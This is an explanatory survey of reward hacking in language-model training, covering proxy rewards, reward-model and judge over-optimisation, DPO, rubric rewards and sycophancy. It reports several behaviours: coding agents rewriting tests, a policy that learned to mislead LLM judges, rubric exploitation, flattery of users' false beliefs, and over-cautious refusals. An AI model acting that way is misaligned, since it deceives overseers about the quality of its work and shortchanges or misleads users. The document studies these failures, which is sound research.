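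In *adversarial* Goodhart, an agent with different goals manipulates the measure. Training can produce similar behaviour without an outside adversary. *Embedded Agency* argues that this is because a search through a large and rich enough space will find some strategies that work as attacks. Wang and colleagues give the example of coding agents, which can earn reward by rewriting the tests that check their work. In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for adversarial strategies, and warned that their results might not hold for stronger models.

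*Embedded Agency* suggests that as optimisation grows stronger, these problems tend to appear roughly in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial, so a developer who has dealt with the early ones can still run into the later ones. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in their gold reward mainly to the extremal kind. This is compatible with Kwa and colleagues' explanation, since answers outside the usual range can have both large errors and low quality. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that retraining the reward model between rounds would reduce the extremal loss but leave the regressional loss unchanged.

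### Proxies that cannot be hacked

Every practical proxy has errors, and *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a strict standard for when they are harmless. A proxy and a true reward are *hackable* over a set of policies if the set contains two policies that they rank in opposite orders. If there is no such pair, the rewards are *unhackable*, and moving to a policy in the set with a higher expected proxy reward never lowers the expected true reward.

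Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because ignoring one of three equal rooms can create ties but can't reverse the ranking of two outcomes. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more together.

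This robot either cleans a room or doesn't. The standard is much harder to meet when policies can act at random, as language models do. Suppose three answers have true qualities of 3, 2 and 1, and a proxy ranks them correctly but scores them 10, 2 and 1. A policy that gives the first answer 30% of the time and the third 70% of the time has an expected proxy reward of 3.7 and an expected quality of 1.6, while a policy that always gives the second answer gets 2 on both. The proxy therefore has to get the relative sizes of the gaps between answers right, as well as their order.

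Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all policies in a finite environment, two unhackable rewards must rank every policy identically unless one of them is constant. This is because expected reward is linear in how often the policy takes each action in each situation, and two non-constant linear functions that never disagree about which of two points is higher must increase in the same direction. The result still holds when only policies with nearly the highest proxy reward are considered, because that set contains a continuous range of policies. It does not apply to a finite set, such as ten saved versions of a model. If the members of such a set behave differently, there is always a non-constant unhackable proxy that ranks them differently from the true reward, for example by treating two of them as equal.

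Even so, a hackable proxy may be safe to use. In the three-answer example, training on the proxy to the end would produce the best answer every time. The standard also counts reversals that training would never encounter, such as an excellent policy with a low proxy reward. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the standard is arguably too strict and that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking.

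### The geometry of the turning point

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman et al., 2024) explains why true reward can rise and then fall during training on a proxy. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are the frequencies with which it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, and each reward corresponds to a direction in that space. Training on the proxy moves the point roughly in the proxy's direction. If the directions of the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, the true reward rises too. Eventually the point reaches a face, where a frequency has dropped to zero and can go no lower, so the point has to turn and move along the face. After the turn, the proxy reward keeps rising, but the true reward may start to fall.

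One prompt with three possible answers is enough to show this.

| Answer | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clear and accurate | 4 | 4 |
| Confident and wrong | 1 | 5 |
| Incoherent | 0 | 0 |

A policy that gives each answer a third of the time has an expected true reward of 1.67. The steepest path moves probability away from the incoherent answer, with two thirds of it going to the confident answer and one third to the clear one. When the incoherent answer reaches zero, the confident answer has 56%, the clear one has 44%, and the true reward has risen to 2.33. From there, the proxy reward can rise only if the confident answer replaces the clear one, and the true reward falls to 1 when the replacement is complete. The early gains came from removing the answer that scores lowest on both rewards, and they hid the effect of the two rewards ranking the other answers in opposite order.

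Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from this picture. Given an upper limit θ on the angle between the two rewards, the rule stops training when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its gain in the unobstructed direction. In the example, the angle is 57 degrees, so the threshold is 84% of the initial rate. The rate drops to 19% at the turn, so the rule stops training there.

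They tested their account on small simulated environments such as grids and trees, with no language models. The true reward fell from its peak in 19.3% of the experiments, and the rule prevented every fall. It also sometimes stopped training when the true reward would have kept rising, and lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. If a developer underestimates the angle, the rule offers no protection in the worst case.

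### Correlation under the starting policy

Developers rarely know how a proxy compares with the true reward over all possible policies. At best, they have compared the two on answers from the starting policy. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore define reward hacking relative to that policy. They call a proxy *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward is r, a positive number, on the starting policy's behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the starting policy. This definition is narrower than Karwowski and colleagues' measure, which counts any fall in true reward from its peak.

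One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a program controls some of the cars. When people drive normally, a higher average speed goes with shorter journeys, so speed is a reasonable proxy. The trained policy raised the average speed by blocking the on-ramps, which let the highway traffic move freely while the cars on the ramps stood still. In their language-model experiment, a large reward model supplied the gold reward. The starting policy's gold reward was 16.37, and training on a smaller reward model without regularisation reduced it to 9.16.

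Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the gain in true reward:

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [ proxy gain − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) ],

with both gains in standard deviations under the starting policy. The chi-squared divergence χ² is the average of π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) − 1 over the new policy's answers. It uses the ratio of probabilities, where KL divergence uses the logarithm, so it grows much faster when the new policy favours answers that used to be rare.

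For best-of-n sampling without ties, χ² is n²/(2n − 1) − 1. If r is 0.9 and the proxy scores are normally distributed, the formula guarantees a true gain of at least 0.66 standard deviations for the best of 16. It guarantees no gain for the best of 100, because the penalty of 3.06 is larger than the proxy gain of 2.51. At r = 0.71, the correlation in the equal-variance example, it already guarantees no gain at n = 16. True quality still keeps rising in that example because the errors are independent and normal, but we can't tell from a correlation measured on ordinary answers whether we are in that case or one where the highest-scoring answers are bad.

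The true reward is most uncertain for answers the starting policy never gives. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) plan for the worst true reward that fits its measured correlation with the proxy, and note that this worst case can be arbitrarily low for such answers.

### Independent and shared errors

The effect of errors in a training set of thousands of selected answers depends on what those errors have in common. Suppose a developer selects the best of 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts, using the score in which quality and error have equal variances. Each selected answer has an expected quality of 1.8 and an expected error of 1.8. If the errors are independent, one answer wins partly because the score happens to overrate a phrase in it, and another partly because the score happens to overrate its format. On average,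 the selected answers are 1.8 points better than ordinary ones, but a typical irrelevant feature differs by only about 0.01 standard deviations. The policy can therefore learn little from them except quality, unless it memorises individual answers.

If errors of the same size instead always come from how confident an answer sounds, the selected answers have the same expected quality as before, but they also sound 1.8 standard deviations more confident than usual. The policy can learn to sound confident as easily as it can learn to give better answers. Adding more prompts doesn't help, because it only makes the pattern clearer. Further rounds compound this shared error, as they did with padding, whereas independent errors fall on different answers each time.

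Real scores are likely to have many errors that recur across prompts. Wang and colleagues argue that easily measured features, such as length and deferential formatting, tend to dominate a score. These features then raise the scores of answers to many prompts.

Combining several scorers helps only to the extent that their errors differ. If each scorer's error has variance 1 and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of k scorers has error variance ρ + (1 − ρ)/k. Ten scorers with independent errors reduce the variance to 0.1. At a correlation of 0.5, ten scorers reduce it only to 0.55, and no number of scorers can bring it below 0.5.

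## Learned reward models and the rise and fall of true quality

Nobody knows in advance what errors a reward model will learn from its comparisons. Researchers have therefore trained policies against reward models and measured how quality changed, usually using a larger model instead of human judges.

### The gold-model experiment

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used models from the GPT-3 family. Their gold reward was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following system. A policy wrote pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions, and the gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, always marking the answer it scored higher as better. The team trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. They optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling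 or reinforcement learning, and recorded both scores. As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and later fell.

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A 12-million-parameter proxy scored "A sponge" highest among ten samples, but an answer about a tornado highest among 100. The tornado answer had a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34, while the sponge answer had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Results on single prompts are erratic, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts.

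### Two curves

The average gold score followed a simple curve for each method. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and set the starting policy's average gold score to zero. Then

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β·ln d).

The constants α and β are fitted to the data and differ between the two methods. (This β is unrelated to the constant in DPO.) The square root of the KL divergence is a natural scale because a small change to the policy alters the expected reward in proportion to the size of the change, but the KL divergence in proportion to the square of that size. Roughly, α is the initial rate of gain and β determines how soon the gain turns into a loss.

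For best-of-n, the slope of the gold score curve is α − 2βd, so the score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). This table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Samples (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The peak is flat, so a developer who stopped at 16 samples would have 90% of the possible gain, and one who continued to 1,000 would lose little.

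For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at ln d = α/β − 1, where it equals β·d. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the peak is at about 20 nats, with a gold score of 0.90. Lowering β to 0.15 moves the peak to about 106 nats and raises its gold score to 1.55, because the peak's position depends exponentially on α/β. The formula probably fails very close to the starting policy, where it gives an infinitely steep rise.

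Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment with up to 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new gold scores well. This successful prediction is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they already had. They couldn't find an equally good formula for the proxy scores.

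Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same point. In *Lecture 9* of his RLHF course, Lambert puts the difference at about ten times. A divergence that is safe for one method may therefore not be safe for the other. The methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

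### Size, data and the KL penalty

With larger proxies, the gold score peaked later and higher. In reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every proxy size, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. For best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. Halving β in the table's example would double the best gold score and quadruple the KL divergence at which it occurs.

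More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, while going through the same data four times instead of once did not raise it.

Policy size had little effect on over-optimisation. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with better answers than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. The team tested only these two sizes, so they could have missed a trend over a wider range.

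The KL penalty, the usual safeguard, did no more than early stopping would have. It made training settle closer to the starting policy, but at any given distance from that policy, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. The proxy score at each distance was higher with the penalty, so a developer who watched only the proxy would have overrated the policy. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

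### Anthropic's two preference models

Earlier in 2022, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues had looked for over-optimisation without a gold model. They split Anthropic's human comparisons in half and trained separate reward models, which they called preference models, on each half. They then trained policies against a preference model from one half and compared its scores with those of a preference model from the other. The scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the preference model used in training gave the policy higher scores than the held-out one did. Larger preference models were more robust to over-optimisation than smaller ones.

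This test can expose errors that one preference model learned from its own half of the data. But if the labellers favoured long answers, both halves would contain that preference and both models would reward length. Bai and colleagues call the experiments inconclusive because the two models may fail in the same ways.

They also asked crowdworkers to compare versions of a policy saved at different points in training. The policy improved a great deal, but by less than its preference model had predicted. Much of the shortfall came from a mismatch between training and testing rather than from over-optimisation. During training, the policy added a single reply to an existing conversation, whereas the crowdworkers held whole conversations with it. When the team applied the preference model to those conversations, its predictions came much closer to the crowdworkers' choices.

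A policy can be over-optimised for one goal and under-optimised for another. Earlier in Bai and colleagues' project at Anthropic, many policies answered any remotely sensitive question with the same exaggerated caution, for example by recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. A policy's scores on prompts designed to provoke harmful answers were near the top of the range in the human comparison data, while its scores on ordinary requests for help were well within the range. Refusing is easy to learn and scores well on harmful prompts, so the researchers partly corrected the problem by training on a larger share of ordinary requests.

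### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model whose errors the policy could exploit, but it over-optimises too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) compared DPO with two related methods, IPO and SLiC. The three methods differ only in their loss functions. The DPO loss always falls as the margin between the preferred and rejected responses grows, while IPO penalises any departure from a fixed margin.

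The team trained models from the open Pythia family, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts. They tried seven values of the constant that controls how closely the policy is held to the reference model, and GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with those in the dataset. For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. The 6.9-billion-parameter models with the loosest constraints usually did best after a quarter of one pass through the data, and further training made them worse. The smallest models began to over-optimise almost at once. IPO was the least affected, and with the largest model it showed little or no decline.

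Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. Their best-of-n curve, a quadratic in d, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning curve, so these data are not enough to choose between the two.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to training data that don't fully determine the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and the data contain two comparisons, in which one labeller preferred the first response to the second and another preferred the second to the first. If the reference policy gives these two responses equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the trained policy also gives them equal probability. A policy that gives them 49% each and the third response 2% has the same loss as one that gives them 1% each and the third 98%, even if the third is gibberish, because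 no comparison includes it.

Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible responses, so many policies fit them equally well. In a small artificial task with one preference pair, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data. A fall in the probability of the chosen responses is not in itself a fault, however, since win rates in the summarisation experiments improved at first as this probability fell and dropped only when it had fallen further.

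Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the policy's accuracy at ranking preference pairs predicted the win rate. Correcting for length didn't remove the decline, so the models were exploiting more than length. This problem would remain even if every preference label were right. When a developer uses a proxy to label the pairs, the proxy's errors add to it.

### How many comparisons a policy can use

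Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped but had no clean formula for how much. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes that the gain in true quality grows roughly as √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows.

In their model, the true quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. They prove that no method of using the comparisons can gain more than

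σ · √( 2 · min( K, ln(1 + 2pM) ) ).

The proof gives two limits on the gain, and the lower one applies. The limit from K would hold even if the developer knew the true quality of every answer, because a policy that stays close to its starting point can't give much probability to the rare answers that are far better than average. A general inequality for KL divergence shows that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive number t. This expression is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

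The limit from M arises because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers and give no information about the rest, whose expected quality remains average. On average, at most 2pM of the compared answers are relevant to a new prompt, and the policy can do no better than give the best of them. The expected maximum of N draws from the normal distribution is at most σ√(2 ln N) above the mean. The policy can also give an average answer from outside the data, which adds the 1 inside the logarithm.

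Aouad and colleagues also show that a developer can come close to the limit by comparing every pair within a set of about √(2M) answers, which gives their full ranking, and then choosing from that ranking. When K and M are large, the resulting gain is within a factor of about √2 of the limit. The result also holds for noisy labels, though it may require more comparisons.

They advise letting K grow in step with ln(pM). A smaller budget wastes information in the comparisons, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. If p is 1%, 100,000 comparisons support about 7.6 nats and a gain of at most 3.9σ. A million comparisons support about 9.9 nats and 4.5σ, so ten times the data raises the limit on the gain by only 14%. Nobody knows p for real prompts, so the rule is more useful for adjusting a budget than for setting one. Each tenfold increase in data justifies about 2.3 more nats, which for best-of-n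 means raising n in proportion to the number of comparisons.

To test the formula, the team used a 70-billion-parameter Llama reward model as the gold model and trained Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They increased M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt. For each proxy, they found the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 samples. With the smallest proxy, √ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

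Plain ln M explained 99.0%, so that experiment barely distinguishes it from √ln M. The two are almost linearly related over this range of M. When noise reversed about a third of the preference labels, ln M fitted the smallest proxy's results slightly better. When the labels were exact, √ln M fitted the larger proxies' results better. Returns to more data seem to diminish roughly logarithmically, but the exact form is less certain.

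The theorem limits the gain in true quality but does not predict its fall. In the theorem's ideal case, the proxy score of an answer is its expected true quality given the comparisons, and optimising that score harder never lowers expected quality. The fall must come from ways that real proxies depart from this ideal. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers that imitates reinforcement learning, but left human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

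### Retraining the reward model

Bai and colleagues used iterated RLHF with human labellers, updating their models roughly every week. In a controlled test, they trained one policy on about 44,000 comparisons of early models' answers and another on the same number of comparisons, about a third from the early models and the rest from improved ones. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy.

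Gao and colleagues' curve implies a large benefit from repetition. If k rounds of retraining each cover a distance d/k, and α and β stay the same, the final gold score is

R = d · (α − β·ln d + β·ln k).

This is k times the gain from a single round of length d/k, so every round should help as much as the first.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* tested four rounds of RLHF, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model as the labeller, a 410-million-parameter policy and proxies of 70 and 160 million parameters. Over-optimisation decreased over the rounds, but no variant eliminated it, and the gains levelled off after about three rounds. In the first round, the gold score collapsed to negative values once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept positive gold scores at such distances.

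Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, although training the reward model then takes more compute with every round. Training on only the latest comparisons, or on a fixed-size sample from all rounds, gave lower gold scores. With the smaller proxies, combining the reward models from different rounds worked less well than pooling the data.

Results also depended on where each round's policy started. Restarting from the original supervised model was the most robust option, and continuing from the previous round's policy was the least. The continued policy over-optimised in the early rounds and never recovered, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Its answers had become less varied, so later rounds had less to work with. Starting from a blend of the earlier policies' weights improved the average steadily, but it did not rescue the runs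 that had over-optimised most.

These results are evidence against the assumption that each round repeats the first, although the models were small. STaR restarts from the original model every round, but many self-improving loops continue from the latest policy, which was the riskiest choice in these experiments even with new labels from the gold model.

### A small bias towards agreement

Retraining and extra data help a reward model match its labels more closely, but they do not correct bias in the labels. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse a bias among labellers towards answers that agree with the user. They assume a reward model trained on unlimited data and a policy that optimises it exactly, so their analysis does not depend on errors in learning.

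Suppose that users state a false belief, and the starting policy agrees with it in 20% of its answers and corrects it in the rest. When labellers compare an agreeing answer with a correcting one, they choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the agreeing answer therefore scores ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2 points, higher. If the answers' scores differ in no other way, training with a KL penalty with coefficient c multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.2/c). The share of agreeing answers rises from 20% to 23% at c = 1, to 65% at c = 0.1, and to 93% at c = 0.05, even though labellers preferred agreement only 55% of the time.

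In general, Shapira and colleagues show that the change in the share of agreeing answers is

Cov(A, w) / E[w],

where A is 1 for an agreeing answer and 0 for a correcting one, w = exp(r/c) is the weight that training gives an answer with reward r, and the averages are over the starting policy's answers. The same kind of covariance decides whether filtering improves true quality. Best-of-n has an equivalent formula with weights based on each answer's percentile. If the starting policy nearly always corrects the user, A hardly varies and there is little for moderate optimisation to amplify.

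Whether weak optimisation favours agreement depends on the average log-odds with which labellers prefer it, which can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose agreement wins 60% of the time in nine-tenths of the comparisons and 1% of the time in the remaining tenth, where the agreeing answers are dangerous. It wins 54% of the time overall, but its average log-odds are about −0.1, so the reward model scores corrections higher on average. Strong optimisation can still favour agreement if a few agreeing answers have extremely high rewards.

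Shapira and colleagues then looked for the bias in public reward models. They took factual questions, added a user's wrong belief to each, and generated 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. When they applied best-of-n to another model's answers, increasing n made agreement with the false belief more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

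They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of answers that agree with a false belief. They prove that, among policies no more sycophantic than the starting policy, a suitable penalty gives the one closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF result. They didn't train a policy with this penalty. It also requires a reliable detector of agreement, which a policy could learn to exploit.

OpenAI met a similar problem in practice when it released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. The updated model endorsed almost anything users told it, and OpenAI withdrew it three days later. According to Lambert's summary of OpenAI's account, the training included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which outweighed the main rewards. Offline tests looked good and users in trials preferred the new version, though some expert testers had said it felt off. Shapira and colleagues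 conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, as ChatGPT users do, but they have not tested this.

### The gold model is also a model

An experiment with a gold model can't detect a bias like this one. If the gold model gives higher scores to agreeable answers, a policy that learns to flatter appears to improve on both the proxy and the gold score. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any difference between the labels and what people want. Their curves show how far a proxy departs from the model that labelled its data.

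The sponge riddle shows that the difference can be large for a single prompt. When Gao and colleagues raised the number of samples to 30,000, the proxy gave its highest score to an answer that described a pothole as a structural weakness that lets water in. The gold model gave this answer 0.55 and the sponge answer 0.48.

The gold and proxy models may also share errors, since developers often build both from similar language models. A policy that exploited a shared error would raise both scores, so the gap between them would understate the gap between the proxy score and true quality. Human labellers are less consistent than a gold model that always marks the higher-scoring answer as better, so a proxy trained on the same number of human comparisons may be less accurate. The rise followed by a fall probably carries over to human preferences, but there is less reason to expect the peak at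 the same point, since its position depends on constants fitted to one model's scores.

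## Language models as judges, including of their own answers

A language-model judge can write out an argument before it grades an answer, whereas a reward model outputs only a score. Developers can also change what a judge looks for by editing its instructions. Both features ought to make a judge harder to exploit. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by repeating Gao and colleagues' gold-model experiment with judges in place of reward models.

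### Judges that reason before they grade

Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. It graded answers to a broad mix of instructions on a scale of 0 to 9, and the team used about 164,000 of these grades to train smaller judges from the Qwen3 family. Non-reasoning judges learned to output the grade directly. Reasoning judges learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and grades, and were then trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded grades close to the gold judge's. The team trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against these judges, using GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. The gold judge then graded the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

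Most policies trained against non-reasoning judges eventually earned the top grade of 9 from the judge used in training, while their gold scores followed the familiar pattern of rising and then falling. Larger judges delayed the fall and raised the peak, as larger reward models had done in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but even a 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent the fall, and neither did adding a KL penalty.

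With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. In most gold-model experiments, this would count as success. But when the team read 100 answers from one of the policies trained with these judges, they found that it consistently used the same strategy to mislead the judge into giving high grades, at the expense of helping the user. The policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, had learned the strategy while training with a 4-billion-parameter judge, and the strategy also worked on the much larger gold judge. The team rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to add warnings about such answers, but it was still misled.

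The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The Llama policy won about 90% of the creative-writing comparisons, ahead of Gemini 2.5 and close to OpenAI's o3. It won only 39% of the comparisons on a set of hard prompts. Another Llama policy, trained against a judge that compared answers in pairs, won 86% of those, almost level with o3. The policies built on the two other base models did less well, so a policy doesn't always find a weakness that other judges share.

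Before training any policies, the team measured how closely each judge agreed with the gold judge on 738 ordinary examples. This table shows that agreement (100 is perfect, 0 is chance) alongside what happened to the policies' gold scores.

| Judge | Agreement | Policies' gold scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, imitated the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |
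| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoned without imitation | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, imitated the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 4B, reasoned without imitation | 85.1 | Rose, then fell |

A judge's agreement on a static test did not predict whether policies would exploit it. Policies exploited the judge with the highest agreement, while gold scores kept rising for policies trained with a small judge near the bottom of the table. The test contained answers from ordinary models, and training moved the policies towards kinds of answer that the test did not include.

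Liu and colleagues conclude that a judge needs access to enough of the gold judge's reasoning. Judges that had learned to reason for only about 43 tokens (word pieces) per grade did much worse than those that reasoned for about 980. A less encouraging explanation is that bad arguments that work on the gold judge may also work on a judge that has learned to reason like it, so a policy that learns to deceive one can deceive both. In this experiment, the team had to read the answers to discover the problem.

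A judge can also pass an accuracy test and still introduce a bias that the test didn't measure. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, Qian (2026) used a judge to label pairs of short Chinese essays from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. The judge had picked the right text in all 16 of its qualifying trials, and it labelled each pair twice, with the order swapped. It preferred the shorter essay in 68% of the pairs on which its two verdicts agreed. After DPO on 240 such pairs, the median essay length fell from 237 characters to 75, although the prompts asked for about 300. Training on 90 pairs of nearly equal length still reduced it to 121, which Qian attributes to the judge's preference for a conversational style that tends to be brief. This is a small experiment with one judge, but the bias was the opposite of the more common preference for long answers, so a standard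 length penalty would have made it worse.

### Rewards from rubrics

A rubric replaces one overall grade with several narrower questions, each of which should be easier to answer correctly. Let w be a criterion's weight, positive for something the answer should contain and negative for something it should avoid. Let g be 1 if the judge decides that the criterion applies to the answer and 0 if not. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define the reward as

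R = [ Σ₊ w·g + Σ₋ |w|·(1 − g) ] / Σ |w|,

where Σ₊ runs over the positive criteria, Σ₋ over the negative ones and Σ over all of them.

Suppose the rubric for the vaccine explanation gives 5 points for saying how a vaccine prepares the body, 3 for a comparison a ten-year-old would recognise, and −4 for a false statement. An accurate answer that explains the mechanism but offers no comparison scores (5 + 0 + 4)/12, or 0.75. If the judge mistakes a technical aside for a suitable comparison, the score rises to 1. An answer that says only "I don't know" scores 0.33 because it contains nothing false.

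Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. For each subject, one training run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, gpt-oss-120b, which Liu and colleagues had used as their gold judge. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers against the same rubrics but was not used in training. On answers from the untrained model, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92% in both subjects.

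The team compared each policy with its own earlier version every 25 training steps. A criterion is *newly credited* if the training judge marks it as met now but did not do so 25 steps before. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

exploitation rate = Σ w·N·J / Σ w·N,

where N is 1 for a newly credited criterion and J is 1 if the whole panel rejects it.

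Under the weak judge, this rate rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The reward from the weak judge climbed steeply, while the panel's score rose much less and then levelled off. With policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the medical rate also started at about 39% and rose by about 25 points, so using a more capable policy did not prevent the problem. Under the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

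A judge can produce rates like these without being wrong very often. The weak judge wrongly credited about 10% of all the medical criteria on the untrained model's answers. But according to the panel, those answers earned only about a quarter of the available reward, so false credits already made up a large share of the total. The rate can also rise either because a policy is learning more ways to gain false credit or because it is running out of genuine improvements to make. The weak judge's results are consistent with both explanations.

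The figures for the strong judge are harder to interpret. On a separate set of answers, it matched human experts about as well as the panel members did, so some of the credits that the panel rejected may have been correct. The weak judge matched the experts less well, which makes the difference between the two training judges better supported than either exploitation rate alone.

HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark from outside the experiment, showed the same contrast. It tests medical conversations against rubrics written by physicians. The policy trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. Its final score was still above the original model's, but the weak judge's reward did not show when to stop training. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still at 0.316 at step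 450.

### Which criteria judges get wrong

The team collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. GPT-5.4 described the reason for each error, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into categories. In 36% of the cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge gave credit when the answer met only some of them. For example, if a criterion asks for a treatment and the reason for it, a judge might give credit for the treatment alone. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer left unstated, such as a warning that a reader could infer from the context. In the remaining 29%, the answer was on the right topic or mentioned a related idea but did not make the specific claim the criterion required.

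The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. The policies seem to have exploited the same kinds of leniency more often, without finding new ones. These recurring errors are the easiest for a policy to learn to exploit, because an answer that touches on many topics without committing to details can benefit from them on almost any prompt.

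### Correct verdicts on an incomplete rubric

A policy can also exploit a rubric when the judge applies it correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the original model's medical answers with those of the policy trained by the strong judge. When given the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without them, the same three models preferred the original on 78.4%. This table gives the panel's average ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7.

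| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| Factual correctness | 4.9 | 4.0 |
| Conciseness | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| Relevance | 5.9 | 4.8 |
| Safety | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Overall | 4.9 | 3.9 |

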